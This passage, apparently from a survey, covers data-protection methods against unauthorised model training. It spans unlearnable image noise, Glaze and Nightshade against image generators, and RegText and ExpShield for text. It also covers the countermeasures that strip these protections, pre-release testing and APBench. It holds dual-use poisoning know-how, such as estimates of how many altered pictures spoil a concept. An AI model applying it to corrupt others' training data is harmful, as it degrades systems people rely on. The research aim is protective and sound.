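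The protector has to compute the gradient of the loss through every crop and colour change, because these alterations could otherwise destroy the noise. Two other contrastive algorithms, MoCo and BYOL, compare the network with a slowly updated copy of itself. Ordinary training sends no gradient through this copy, but He and colleagues found that the noise was 7 to 20 points more effective when they also computed the gradient through the copy.

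With a separate perturbation for each picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.9% for SimCLR, 55.1% for MoCo and 59.6% for BYOL. These figures apply when the protector knows which algorithm the trainer will use. When the noise was computed for SimCLR, accuracy was 82.0% with MoCo and 85.4% with BYOL. Class-wise noise computed for BYOL was more dependable. It kept accuracy between 56.9% and 61.8% on all three algorithms, and also cut the accuracy of ordinary training with labels to about 10%.

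Two of the findings are encouraging for people protecting their pictures. A network that learned its features from protected CIFAR-10 also did worse on other tasks, even when its last layer was trained on clean pictures from the new task. On STL-10, its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 43.1%. Adding protected pictures to clean ones also gave worse results than using the clean ones alone. SimCLR reached 59.1% when 90% of the pictures were protected, compared with 70.6% when it was trained on only the clean tenth. Most of the label-based methods discussed earlier, by contrast, only made the protected pictures less useful.

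The trainer has a simple remedy, though. He et al. randomly deleted a quarter of each picture's pixels and filled them in with matrix completion, a standard method for estimating missing entries in a table of numbers. This restored accuracy to 85.6% for sample-wise noise and 88.2% for class-wise noise.

Wang and colleagues developed faster attacks after noticing that a network's contrastive loss also falls when it trains with labels on strongly altered pictures. They therefore kept two label-based methods but added the crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion of contrastive learning while computing the noise. The error-minimising version is called AUE and the adversarial version AAP. On CIFAR-10, AUE took 2.7 hours and AAP took 2.2, compared with 48 hours for Contrastive Poisoning.

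Wang and colleagues assume that the trainer will try several algorithms, so they judge each method by its worst case. The table gives accuracies on protected data for ordinary training with labels and for the best of four contrastive algorithms. The last column gives the highest accuracy among all five on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, with labels | CIFAR-10, best contrastive | CIFAR-100, best of all |
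|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial | 9.5% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 2.3% | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, for BYOL | 11.0% | 41.8% | 74.7% |
| TUE, for MoCo | 10.1% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 58.2% | 19.2% |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2% | 43.3% | 21.3% |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7% | 35.5% | – |

In the worst case on CIFAR-10, self-ensemble protection did much better than AUE and about as well as class-targeted AAP, although it was not designed for contrastive learning. The new methods have a clearer advantage on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, AUE reduced the accuracy of all five algorithms to 7.5% or less, compared with 62% to 78% on clean images. All these figures come from models whose last layer was trained on protected images, so a trainer with clean labels could do better.

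Resistance to contrastive learning does not carry over to fine-tuning, which undid nearly all of TUE's protection in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### When the trainer uses other labels

A trainer may keep the pictures and discard the labels. Suppose a photographer protects animal pictures by adding one kind of noise to cats and another to dogs, and a trainer then labels them as indoor or outdoor scenes. Both new classes contain cats and dogs, so the noise no longer predicts the label, and the network has to use the content of the pictures.

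*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) finds that neither error-minimising noise nor adversarial perturbations are robust against trainers who relabel the pictures, because both fit the protector's labels too closely. The paper instead ties the noise to clusters, which are groups of pictures that a network places close together regardless of their labels. Zhang and colleagues count this method among the few protective methods that researchers have tested on systems they do not control.

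Clusters should help most when the trainer's classes follow visible similarities. If all close-up portraits carry one pattern and all street scenes another, the patterns predict many labels a trainer might choose. They would predict little if the trainer sorted the same photographs by the year they were taken. A protector who cannot guess the trainer's labels has good reason to prefer clusters to classes, but some labels will always be unrelated to the clusters.

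### Tasks other than classification

Some tasks have no class labels. Ye and colleagues used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor pictures with annotations for many tasks. They protected the pictures with error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise or a one-pixel shortcut, and trained a network on four tasks together: recognising the type of room, finding distinctive points, estimating the distance to each point in the scene, and segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. The protection made almost no difference to the network's performance on any of them. Computing the noise from the combined loss of several tasks did not help either.

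Noise made for one task also failed on another. Noise computed to prevent a network from recognising rooms left segmentation almost as good as on clean pictures. This is plausible because noise that signals "kitchen" contains no information about where the table ends and the floor begins, so the network has to learn that boundary from the picture itself. Face verification kept working for a similar reason, because it used features learned from the content.

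The experiment with four tasks is harder to interpret. The noise did not prevent the network from recognising rooms, the kind of classification task it was supposed to work on. Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks and the fragility of the noise. But if the noise was too weak for classification in this setting, its failure on the other three tasks is weak evidence about whether better noise would transfer to them.

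The kind of segmentation also matters. A poster by Ye and colleagues labels the Taskonomy task as unsupervised 2D segmentation, which groups similar neighbouring pixels without naming the objects. *When Priors Backfire* tests noise on Pascal VOC, where a network has to find and name objects. The scores below measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, and 100 is a perfect match. UnSeg is designed for segmentation.

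| Protection | Aeroplane | Bicycle | Bird | Boat | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 35.6 | 84.4 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| LSP | 41.3 | 50.2 | 63.3 | 46.9 | 57.1 |
| BAIT | 40.0 | 49.0 | 60.4 | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| UnSeg | 30.5 | 16.4 | 58.6 | 19.1 | 40.4 |

BAIT and LSP were both designed for classification, and both lowered the scores for four of the five objects, though the network got better at finding bicycles. Noise made for classification can therefore interfere with segmentation when the task involves naming objects. UnSeg protected every object better, so an owner who expects their images to be used for this kind of segmentation should choose a method made for it.

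### Measuring unlearnability by sharpness

Accuracy depends on the task, so Ye and colleagues looked for a measure based on the training process instead. They reason that a network is learning little if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss. For each layer l and epoch t, their sharpness-aware learnability is

SAL = the maximum of |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)| over all changes v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

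where θₗ holds the layer's weights, L is the loss on the training set, ε limits the size of the weight change, and the other layers stay fixed. A layer with a high SAL lies on a steep part of the loss, where a small step can make a large difference.

They first train a network on clean data, sort the SAL values from each epoch into a high and a low group, and take the midpoint between the two group averages. The average of these midpoints over all epochs is the threshold. They then count the sets of weights above the threshold in each epoch, and define the unlearnable distance (UD) as

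UD = average count with protected data / average count with clean data.

A lower value means stronger protection, despite the name. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average count was 3.32 on clean data and 0.62 with error-minimising noise, which gives 0.62 / 3.32 = 0.187.

| Protection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 UD | 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy | 100 ImageNet classes, UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
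| Error-minimising noise | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
| LSP | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| Class-targeted adversarial | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

UD clearly separates adversarial perturbations from the other methods on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are not true unlearnable examples, because the network still learns, but incorrectly. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that networks trained on such data contain useful features.

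However, UD has serious problems as a measure of protection. A network that has quickly learned a shortcut also has a small, flat loss, so a low UD does not show that it learned nothing. On the ImageNet classes, the one-pixel shortcut and LSP have a UD above 1, although the trained networks were almost useless. Adversarial training and UEraser lowered the UD of error-minimising noise from 0.187 to 0.120 and 0.127 respectively, which would suggest stronger protection, but both are known to restore most of the accuracy.

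The measure does not solve the problem of unknown tasks either. Calculating the loss L requires a task and its labels, and setting the threshold requires training on clean data. UD may help researchers study how a method works, but a protector should rely on accuracy on the tasks that matter to them.

### What "useless for training" can mean

Pictures that people can still understand also remain informative to a model pretrained on photographs. No owner can test every set of labels, pretrained network and task, so nobody can show that a dataset is useless in general. A claim of protection needs to state its conditions, for example that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reaches 14% accuracy after fine-tuning on these pictures with the owner's classes.

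Even at 14%, the trainer still has the pretrained network they downloaded and can fine-tune it again on other pictures. "Useless" can at most mean that the protected pictures add nothing to what the trainer could do without them. The right baseline is therefore the same pretrained network trained on whatever clean data the trainer has, not random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much additional data, computation or effort a trainer needs to recover a usable model. This suits an unknown task better than classifying data as learnable or unlearnable, but pretrained models make the result less favourable to the protector. Adversarial training multiplies the trainer's computing costs, whereas fine-tuning a downloaded network costs less than training from scratch and still recovers much of the accuracy lost to most of the older protection methods.

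## Image generators, text and other kinds of data

An image generator makes new pictures from written prompts, so low accuracy can't be used to measure protection. The protector has succeeded if someone asks for a castle in a certain painter's style and gets it in another style, or asks for a dog and gets a cat. Researchers often have people judge the pictures, because automatic measures of style are unreliable.

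Text-to-image generators usually have three parts. A feature extractor turns each training picture into a list of numbers describing its content and appearance. The main network learns to produce such a list from a caption, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. People trying to protect pictures from unauthorised training look for small changes to a picture that greatly alter its list of numbers.

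Companies train image generators on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more. Anyone can then fine-tune a published generator to imitate one artist. This takes about 20 works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Glaze protects against such fine-tuning, while Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago group, targets the large generator itself.

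### Glaze and the wrong style

Glaze shifts an artwork's features towards those of another style, in three steps:

1. Choose a target style T. Glaze ranks candidate styles by how far their average features lie from the artist's own, and picks one at random from between the middle of the ranking and the farthest quarter.
2. Have an image generator repaint the artwork x in that style with the same subject and composition. Call the result Ω(x, T).
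3. Find the perturbation δ that minimises ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², where Φ is the feature extractor. The LPIPS distance between the original and the protected picture has to stay below a limit, normally 0.05.

Using the repainted version as the target lets δ, whose size is limited, mainly change the features for style. If the target were an unrelated Van Gogh, δ would also have to change the features for subject and layout, which the artist does not need to protect. Fawkes and LowKey, which were designed to block face recognition, do not separate style from other features, and they protected artworks poorly even when their changes were highly visible.

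Shan and colleagues also expected a small shift to do more harm to a generator than to a classifier. A classifier's output changes only when a picture crosses the boundary between two classes, but a generator's output varies continuously, so even a partial shift produces a blend of styles, such as a realistic portrait with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes.

The Glaze researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked artists whether the protection had succeeded. For four living artists, 4.6% of the ratings judged it successful without Glaze and 94.3% with it. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed would post pictures altered as much as those in the test. Almost a third would accept an LPIPS limit of 0.2, at which the changes are plain to see, and many said they already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution.

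Glaze also seemed to work when the training set included clean pictures. When only a quarter of an artist's works were protected, 87.2% of the ratings were still favourable. Classifiers recovered most of their accuracy from far smaller clean shares, but the two results measure different things, since artists counted a clumsy imitation as a success for Glaze. Some artists also doubted that the public would notice the flaws they saw in imitations.

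### Nightshade and the wrong concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that a few thousand altered pictures can still have an effect in a training set of hundreds of millions, because each word appears in few captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the nouns each occur with less than 0.04% of the pictures. A protector who wants to spoil one concept therefore competes only with the pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

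The simplest way is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, and a trainer can easily filter out the mismatched pairs. Nightshade keeps the captions truthful:

1. Collect real pictures of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs.
2. Have a generator produce typical pictures of cats from the prompt "a photo of a cat".
3. Perturb each dog picture so that its features match those of one of the cats, with an LPIPS limit of 0.07.

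Nightshade can alter pictures of dogs so that a person still sees a dog that matches the caption, but a generator trained on them learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Class-targeted adversarial examples mislead classifiers in the same way. Nightshade needs fewer pictures than plain mislabelling because the generated cats it takes these features from are all typical. The altered pictures therefore pull the model in one direction, while ordinary dog pictures differ widely and partly cancel one another out.

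Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 altered pictures were enough to spoil a concept. In a study with 185 participants, most of the spoiled models' pictures did not fit the prompt. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt did not avoid it. In one test with 500 altered pictures, it also survived further training on 200,000 clean ones.

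These are the only results for either tool that go beyond fine-tuning on one artist's work, but they do not reach the scale of commercial pretraining. In an update with 100,000 pictures, only about 100 would relate to dragons, so 100 altered pictures would equal them in number. Shan and colleagues found that the number of altered pictures needed is about 2% of the number of clean pictures of the concept and related concepts. LAION-Aesthetic has about 620,000 pictures related to dragons. If the proportion holds at that size, which nobody has tested, spoiling "dragon" would take about 12,000 altered pictures, all using the same substitute concept. That would be feasible for a film studio or a coordinated group but not for a single illustrator.

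Shan and colleagues also poisoned many concepts in one model, using 100 pictures for each. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL on two standard measures. FID compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. The alignment score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better.

| Concepts spoiled | FID | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
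| 0 | 15.0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 28.5 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 39.6 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 0.21 |
| Random noise instead of pictures | 49.4 | 0.20 |

When 250 concepts were targeted, the model also drew people and seashells badly, although they were not among the targets. But this attack used 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data used to update the model was altered. Shan and colleagues give about the same share for attacks meant to make a classifier generally useless. The model trained from scratch needed 500 targeted concepts for similar damage, which at 100 pictures each would be only about 5% of its data.

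Glaze is closer than Nightshade to the availability attacks described so far. It protects the pictures that the trainer wants to learn from, assumes that most of the training set is protected, and tries to make that set useless for its purpose. A single use of Nightshade is targeted poisoning, since a few pictures cause one chosen mistake in a model trained mainly on other people's work. When owners poison hundreds of concepts together, Nightshade becomes an availability attack, and a more damaging one than Glaze. Shan and colleagues want it to deter trainers from ignoring opt-outs by making that expensive.

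### How durable the two tools are

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on works by ten artists. Paid crowd workers compared two imitations of each artist, one from a generator fine-tuned on protected works and one from a generator fine-tuned on the originals. If protection made no difference, the workers would choose each imitation half the time.

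Imitations made from Glaze-protected works won about 30% of the comparisons when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to get round the protection and only used a different, widely available fine-tuning script. They calculate that the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. When they first processed the pictures with ready-made tools, the median artist's figure rose to 40% or more for all three kinds of protection. A forger who tried several treatments and kept the best results did no worse than with unprotected art.

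The studies disagree partly because they used different judges. The Glaze study asked artists. Hönig and colleagues used crowd workers; most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that would show the tools' limits. Crowd workers may miss details that a painter would notice, but they resemble the people who buy or commission pictures, and if buyers accept an imitation, the artist can lose work. Protection also varied a great deal between artists, and none of the tools lets artists check how well it works for them.

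The Glaze team objected that IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze's protection, relied on automatic scores and did poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both points and found that their own methods worked about equally well on living and historical artists. They told the Glaze team before publishing, and the team released version 2.1 to resist these methods, but the update helps only with new uploads.

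The filters that Shan and colleagues tried in 2023 detected fewer than half of the pictures altered with Nightshade. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a system that detected them with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection, according to the University of Cambridge. Shan and colleagues had argued that owners achieve their aim if trainers detect the pictures and leave them out, and Yu and Sakuma argue the same for parameter matching. But LightShed lets trainers clean the pictures and use them.

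*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reported that general-purpose image generators removed the perturbations of six protection schemes better than specialised methods did. A forger therefore no longer needs to know which tool the artist used.

Both tools were still available in November 2026. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* listed version 2.2 as current, and the announced improvement was support for newer graphics cards. Shan and colleagues had warned from the start that Glaze was not a permanent solution.

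### Why text is harder to protect

A protector can raise a pixel's brightness by three levels out of 255 without anyone seeing it, but text has no equivalent change. Words are discrete, so the gradient of the loss does not lead directly to a usable edit. The protector has to search among whole words, and readers can see each one that changes.

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) adapted error-minimising noise to text by searching for word substitutions that lower a surrogate model's loss. The search takes a lot of computation and requires access to the surrogate's weights, and a substitution can change a sentence's meaning. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) note that the method had worked only on small models and a few thousand texts. When they applied it to part of each of three datasets and left the rest clean, larger models mostly learned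 about as well as from unprotected text. This was a hard test for the method, because the clean data would have weakened any protection.

### Inserted words as shortcuts

Java and colleagues' own method, RegText, inserts words instead of replacing them and needs no surrogate. It is a shortcut method for labelled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The protector looks for words that are rare but go with one class, and gives each word w a score for each class y:

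score = log₂( p(w, y)³ / (p(w) × p(y)) ) − 2 × log₂(1 + F).

- p(w, y) is the share of all words in the dataset that are w in a text of class y.
- p(w) and p(y) are the overall shares of the word and of the class.
- F is the number of times the word occurs.

Suppose a set of reviews has a million words, half of them in positive reviews. The director's name "Nolan" occurs 20 times, 19 of them in positive reviews, and scores −39.2. "Good" occurs 10,000 times, 6,000 of them in positive reviews, and scores −41.1. "Film" occurs 20,000 times, equally in both classes, and scores −41.9. RegText would choose "Nolan", which has the highest score, and insert it at random places in the positive reviews so that the name becomes the shortcut.

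Java and colleagues inserted one word per class for IMDb film reviews and for AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, and ten per class for Polarity, a mixture of tasks. They then fine-tuned six language models. The table gives some of the scores on clean test texts:

| Dataset | Model | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After RegText data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | GPT-4o-mini | 91.57% | 97.79% | 87.47% |
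| IMDb | Mistral-7B Instruct | 94.70% | 97.00% | 74.00% |
| IMDb | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.93% | 96.72% | 82.01% |
| AG News | GPT-4o-mini | 77.89% | 98.02% | 83.50% |
| AG News | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.47% | 91.00% | 38.00% |
| Polarity | Mistral-7B | 15.44% | 66.06% | 57.94% |

On IMDb, five of the six models did worse after training on protected reviews than before. An owner wants this result because it gives trainers a reason to leave the reviews alone. Protection was less consistent on other data. Mistral-7B got most of the benefit of the Polarity data despite the inserted words. The models date from 2024, and the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to compressed copies of the open ones, so newer models or fuller training could give different results.

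Java and colleagues argue for choosing rare words because they move a model's weights more than common ones. This is not convincing, because once RegText has put "Nolan" into nearly every positive review, the word is no longer rare in the training data. The shortcut explanation is simpler, because the inserted word predicts the label almost perfectly. Choosing words by score still protected the data somewhat better than choosing them at random. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Polarity improved the model's performance by 31.3 points with clean data, 20.3 with randomly chosen insertions and 12.5 with RegText.

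Anyone using the method would need to check its settings, because the published figures appear to conflict. The paper gives the number of insertions as 1% of the words, rounded down, which would leave every text of under 100 words unchanged. But its similarity scores for AG News, where most items are shorter than that, imply that 4% to 8% of the words were insertions. At that rate a reader will notice them, and a trainer could find them by counting words and looking for any that suddenly appear throughout one class. Java and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms and adding spelling mistakes as a countermeasure, which raised Llama's gain from 12.5 to 18.5 points.

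RegText also needs labels, and most text on the web has none. A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next word, so there are no classes for inserted words to indicate. *ExpShield* (2024) is designed for this kind of learning and protects individual texts from being memorised. It is based on the idea that a model memorises a text mainly through its least predictable words, so it surrounds them with misleading text that a web page can hide from readers. In its fine-tuning experiments, an attack that guesses whether a model was trained on a given text did little better than chance on protected texts. The method is useful for someone who fears that a model will repeat a private post word for word, but it does not lower the model's general performance, so it is not an availability attack.

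### A font that shows readers a different text

ShieldFont, released in July 2026 by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, gives scrapers altered text without visibly changing what people read. The page's source code contains decoy words, which the font displays as the real words through substitution rules normally used to join pairs of letters neatly. In an example from Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, readers see a knight riding his horse into battle, while a scraper that collects the code gets a knight riding his engine.

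ShieldFont replaces about a quarter of the content words with decoys that have the same grammatical role, so that the text stays fluent enough to pass the filters that remove gibberish from training data. According to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, its makers found that 55.8% of protected passages no longer made the same factual claim, and that such text could get through publicly available filtering software. Neither finding shows that training on the altered text makes a model worse. The altered text is also not always fluent. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the text given to scrapers includes a sentence about why the author "beefed microwaving" something.

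ShieldFont uses a fixed list of word swaps rather than a learned perturbation, so the protector needs no surrogate model and makes no assumption about how models learn. A scraper never receives the original words of a ShieldFont page, so better training cannot recover them directly, whereas an unlearnable picture keeps its content. But a scraper who runs text recognition on an image of the page gets the full original text. ShieldFont's makers concede this, and also say that someone who targets a single site could work out the swaps from the font.

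The protection inconveniences people who use screen readers and translators. These tools work from the source code, as scrapers do, so their users have to press a button and wait while the browser solves a puzzle, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer. Search engines that read only the code would presumably index the decoys. In December, *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) described Sans AI, a free font whose text turns into nonsense when someone scrapes it. A quality filter would probably discard such text, which would keep it out of training but wouldn't damage the model.

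### Captioned pictures, sound, scans and video

Models such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions by giving each picture features similar to those of its caption. They use no classes, so *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) adds noise to the picture and a few words to the caption, and the model learns to match the noise with the words. A trainer who discards the captions and has another model write new ones would remove the added words, leaving only the noise. T2UE (2025) computes the noise from a written description alone, so owners don't have to give their pictures to a protection service. Both papers measured how well a trained model could find the right caption for a picture, on collections far smaller than those used to pretrain commercial models.

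For sound, *PosCUDA* (2024) applies CUDA's class-specific filters only to short stretches of each recording. Methods for medical scans similarly confine the noise to selected areas, because doctors need the fine detail. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if the protector perturbs each frame separately, the trainer can compare frames to tell the perturbation from the content. *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (2024) instead computes the protection for a whole scene at once. Hönig and colleagues expect protections for sound and video to have the same weakness as those for pictures.

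## Testing a protected dataset before release

The protector can't change the files once they are public, so they need to find the weaknesses before release. The tests described here are for image classifiers, where researchers have the most experience. For other kinds of data, a protector can run the tests in the same order but replace clean test accuracy with a measure of whatever the trainer wants from the model.

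### The tests in order

1. Before computing any noise, set aside a clean test set, and a smaller clean set for decisions such as when to stop training. Protected pictures can't replace them, because a model that has learned the noise can score nearly 100% on those. Record the highest accuracy during training as well as the final one, because a trainer may stop early. At an accuracy near 20%, sampling error is about 0.8 points either way with 10,000 test pictures, but 3.5 points with 500.
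2. Train one model on all the data in unaltered form, one on only the part that will stay clean, and one on the mixture, with the same number of training steps for each. The three accuracies give the share of value removed, and show whether the protected pictures help the trainer, add nothing or do harm. A test at full coverage can't show this. AUE noise, for example, held accuracy to 18.9% when it covered all of CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues measured 75.6% when 5% of the pictures were clean and 87.6% when 20% were.
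3. Repeat the training with several architectures, including an older one such as VGG and a vision transformer. Start some runs from random weights and some from a downloaded pretrained model, with and without frozen early layers. This catches noise that works only on networks like the surrogate. Run each setting at least three times, since results vary between runs.
4. Put the pictures through ordinary processing. Upload some to the platform where they will appear, download them again, and train on files processed in the same way. Then try the augmentations that trainers commonly use, such as Cutout, Mixup and automatic augmentation. These tests catch protection that a trainer would remove without knowing it was there.
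5. Try to break the protection on purpose. Yu and Sakuma distinguish trainers who merely suspect protection, and so try general countermeasures, from those who know the method and design a countermeasure for it. For the first kind, test greyscale conversion, strong JPEG compression, UEraser, linear projection, a diffusion purifier and adversarial training at several radii. For the second, assume that the trainer has read the paper behind the method and lacks only the secret random settings. If the noise is class-wise, for instance, check whether a few leaked originals are enough to remove it.
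6. Show the processed files to the people who will use them, and measure the largest change in the actual files, because some published methods appear to exceed their stated limits. If viewers object and the protector lowers the budget, the earlier tests need repeating.
7. Report the highest accuracy that any trainer reached, not an average over countermeasures. Add what that trainer would have reached with clean data and without the protected pictures, and what the countermeasure cost. The cost includes computing time, clean pictures and any special knowledge.

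### A worked range for error-minimising noise

Published figures for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 show how much the result depends on the test:

| What the trainer does | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains a ResNet-18 from random weights | 19.93% |
| Adds the most effective of four augmentations, Mixup | 58.51% |
| Fine-tunes a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | 61.82% |
| Uses adversarial training | 79% |

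These figures show a range but do not rank the countermeasures, because the setups differ. The third comes from *When Priors Backfire* and the others from Huang and colleagues. The first two are for sample-wise noise. *When Priors Backfire* lists 16.42% for training from random weights, the same figure Huang and colleagues published for class-wise noise, so its 61.82% may be for class-wise noise too. Its pretrained network also fell well short of the usual 95% on clean pictures, so the noise does not account for the whole gap. The 79% is for a slightly larger budget than usual, and adversarial training reached about 85% with the usual budget.

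The first figure alone describes only a trainer who does nothing unusual. A fairer report would give about 20% for that trainer, about 60% for one who uses strong augmentation or a pretrained model, and 79% to 85% for one who uses roughly ten times the computation. These figures still omit the worst case, the 93.0% that Jiang and colleagues list for greyscale conversion, which takes almost no computation.

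### APBench

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) provides software that runs many of these tests under the same settings. It covers nine protection methods against training with labels, two against training without labels, eight countermeasures and four ordinary augmentations. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, street-view digits and 100 ImageNet classes. In the main tests, every picture has its own perturbation, and the surrogate and the trainer's model are both ResNet-18s. Further tests vary the share of protected pictures, the perturbation budget and the trainer's architecture.

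The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where training on clean data gave 94.32% accuracy. JPEG quality is 10, and HYPO is error-minimising noise computed on a fully trained surrogate.

| Protection | No countermeasure | JPEG | Adversarial training | Highest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 20.78% | 80.72% | 82.51% | 93.61% (UEraser) |
| HYPO | 70.38% | 85.21% | 81.49% | 88.44% (UEraser) |
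| REM | 17.47% | 85.44% | 77.46% | 92.43% (UEraser) |
| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 83.57% | 76.85% | 92.17% (UEraser) |
| Neural tangent attack | 22.76% | 68.72% | 69.70% | 86.78% (UEraser) |
| Class-targeted adversarial | 6.27% | 84.08% | 79.92% | 87.75% (AVATAR) |
| LSP | 13.06% | 80.14% | 81.38% | 92.83% (UEraser) |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.74% | 84.75% | 81.15% | 90.12% (UEraser) |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69% | 78.48% | 14.95% | 78.48% (JPEG) |

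HYPO's 70.38% supports Huang and colleagues' decision to use a surrogate that has barely begun to train. The other eight methods look strong in the first column, but for each of them at least one countermeasure raised accuracy to 78% or more. JPEG compression did better than adversarial training against six of the nine methods and needs far less computation. A protector who expects the computation needed for adversarial training to deter unauthorised use therefore also has to show that JPEG compression fails.

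UEraser was the most effective countermeasure against seven methods in tests by Qin and colleagues, who also developed it. They presumably know how to run it well, since Meng and colleagues recovered far less accuracy with it. The one-pixel shortcut's good result is also uncertain, because Cutout reached only 52.98% accuracy against it in Qin and colleagues' tests, much less than in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

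Countermeasures recovered less accuracy on larger pictures. On the 100 ImageNet classes, training on clean data gave 72.44% accuracy, while the best countermeasure tested raised accuracy from 2.94% to 44.07% for error-minimising noise and from 3.66% to 42.14% for REM. These tests did not include AVATAR or adversarial training. The results suggest that a protector should test pictures at the size they will appear, since results on CIFAR-10 may exaggerate what a trainer can recover from larger ones.

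A larger perturbation budget gave limited extra protection. With a limit of 16 levels on CIFAR-10, training with UEraser still reached 88.09% accuracy against error-minimising noise. The same kind of noise remained effective across architectures. At the usual limit, four other networks trained without a countermeasure reached between 13.60% and 15.62%.

According to the *APBench* repository, two vision transformers were added after the software's first version, and the paper was published in a journal in August 2024. The protection methods listed there all date from 2023 or earlier, so a protector who wants to use BAIT, MI-UE or deep hiding has to add the method. The listed options also don't include pretrained starting weights. The paper gives the length of training on CIFAR-10 as 200 epochs in one place and 50 in another, so anyone reproducing the 2023 results should take the settings from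 the code.

### A certificate for networks near a surrogate

However many networks a protector trains on the dataset, another might reach higher test accuracy. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) therefore calculate an upper limit on clean test accuracy that holds for a whole set of networks. They presented the work at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

The set consists of networks with the surrogate's architecture and weights near its own. If θ̂ stands for the surrogate's weights after training on the protected pictures, the weights of a network in the set are

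θ̂ + v + random noise, with ‖v‖ ≤ η.

The shift v can point in any direction, but its length over all the weights together cannot exceed the radius η. The random noise changes each weight separately and has a standard deviation of σ. For every permitted shift, a network drawn in this way stays at or below the certified accuracy with a probability of at least 90%. The protector finds that accuracy in three steps:

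1. Train the surrogate on the protected pictures.
2. Add random noise to its weights 1,000 times, measure the clean test accuracy of each resulting network, and sort the results.
3. Read off the accuracy at the position q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + η/σ), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain number of standard deviations. Then move slightly higher to allow for sampling error.

With η = 0.3 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and η/σ is 1.2, so q̄ is Φ(2.48), or 99.3%. Only about seven of the 1,000 networks lie above that quantile. Increasing the radius η raises q̄ further, until 1,000 networks are too few to give a result.

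Wang and colleagues also use random changes to the weights to make better noise. They keep the alternating loop of error-minimising noise but average the loss over several randomly changed copies of the surrogate:

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum over δᵢ of the average over ω of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ + ω), yᵢ) ],

where ω is the random change. The result, which they call provably unlearnable examples (PUE), should mislead the surrogate's neighbours as well as the surrogate itself. They use class-wise noise because the surrogate did not train well with sample-wise noise.

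On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy for PUE rose from 10.24% at a radius of 0.001 to 13.59% at 0.3. Noise computed without the random changes gave 15.75% at 0.3. With σ = 0.8 and a radius of 1, the certified accuracy was 13.72% for PUE and 15.17% for the other noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, PUE's advantage at a radius of 0.3 was small, with a certified accuracy of 1.95% against 2.13%.

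A low certified accuracy can reflect a fragile surrogate rather than good protection. With an ordinary surrogate, error-minimising noise had a certified accuracy of 10.27% at a radius of 0.3, lower than PUE's, mainly because random changes break such a surrogate. Wang and colleagues therefore also train the surrogate with random changes, so that it tolerates them and nearby networks are more likely to do well. When they trained surrogates this way on finished datasets, the certified accuracies were almost the same: 13.20% for PUE, 13.38% for the one-pixel shortcut and 13.43% for error-minimising noise.

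### What the certificate leaves out

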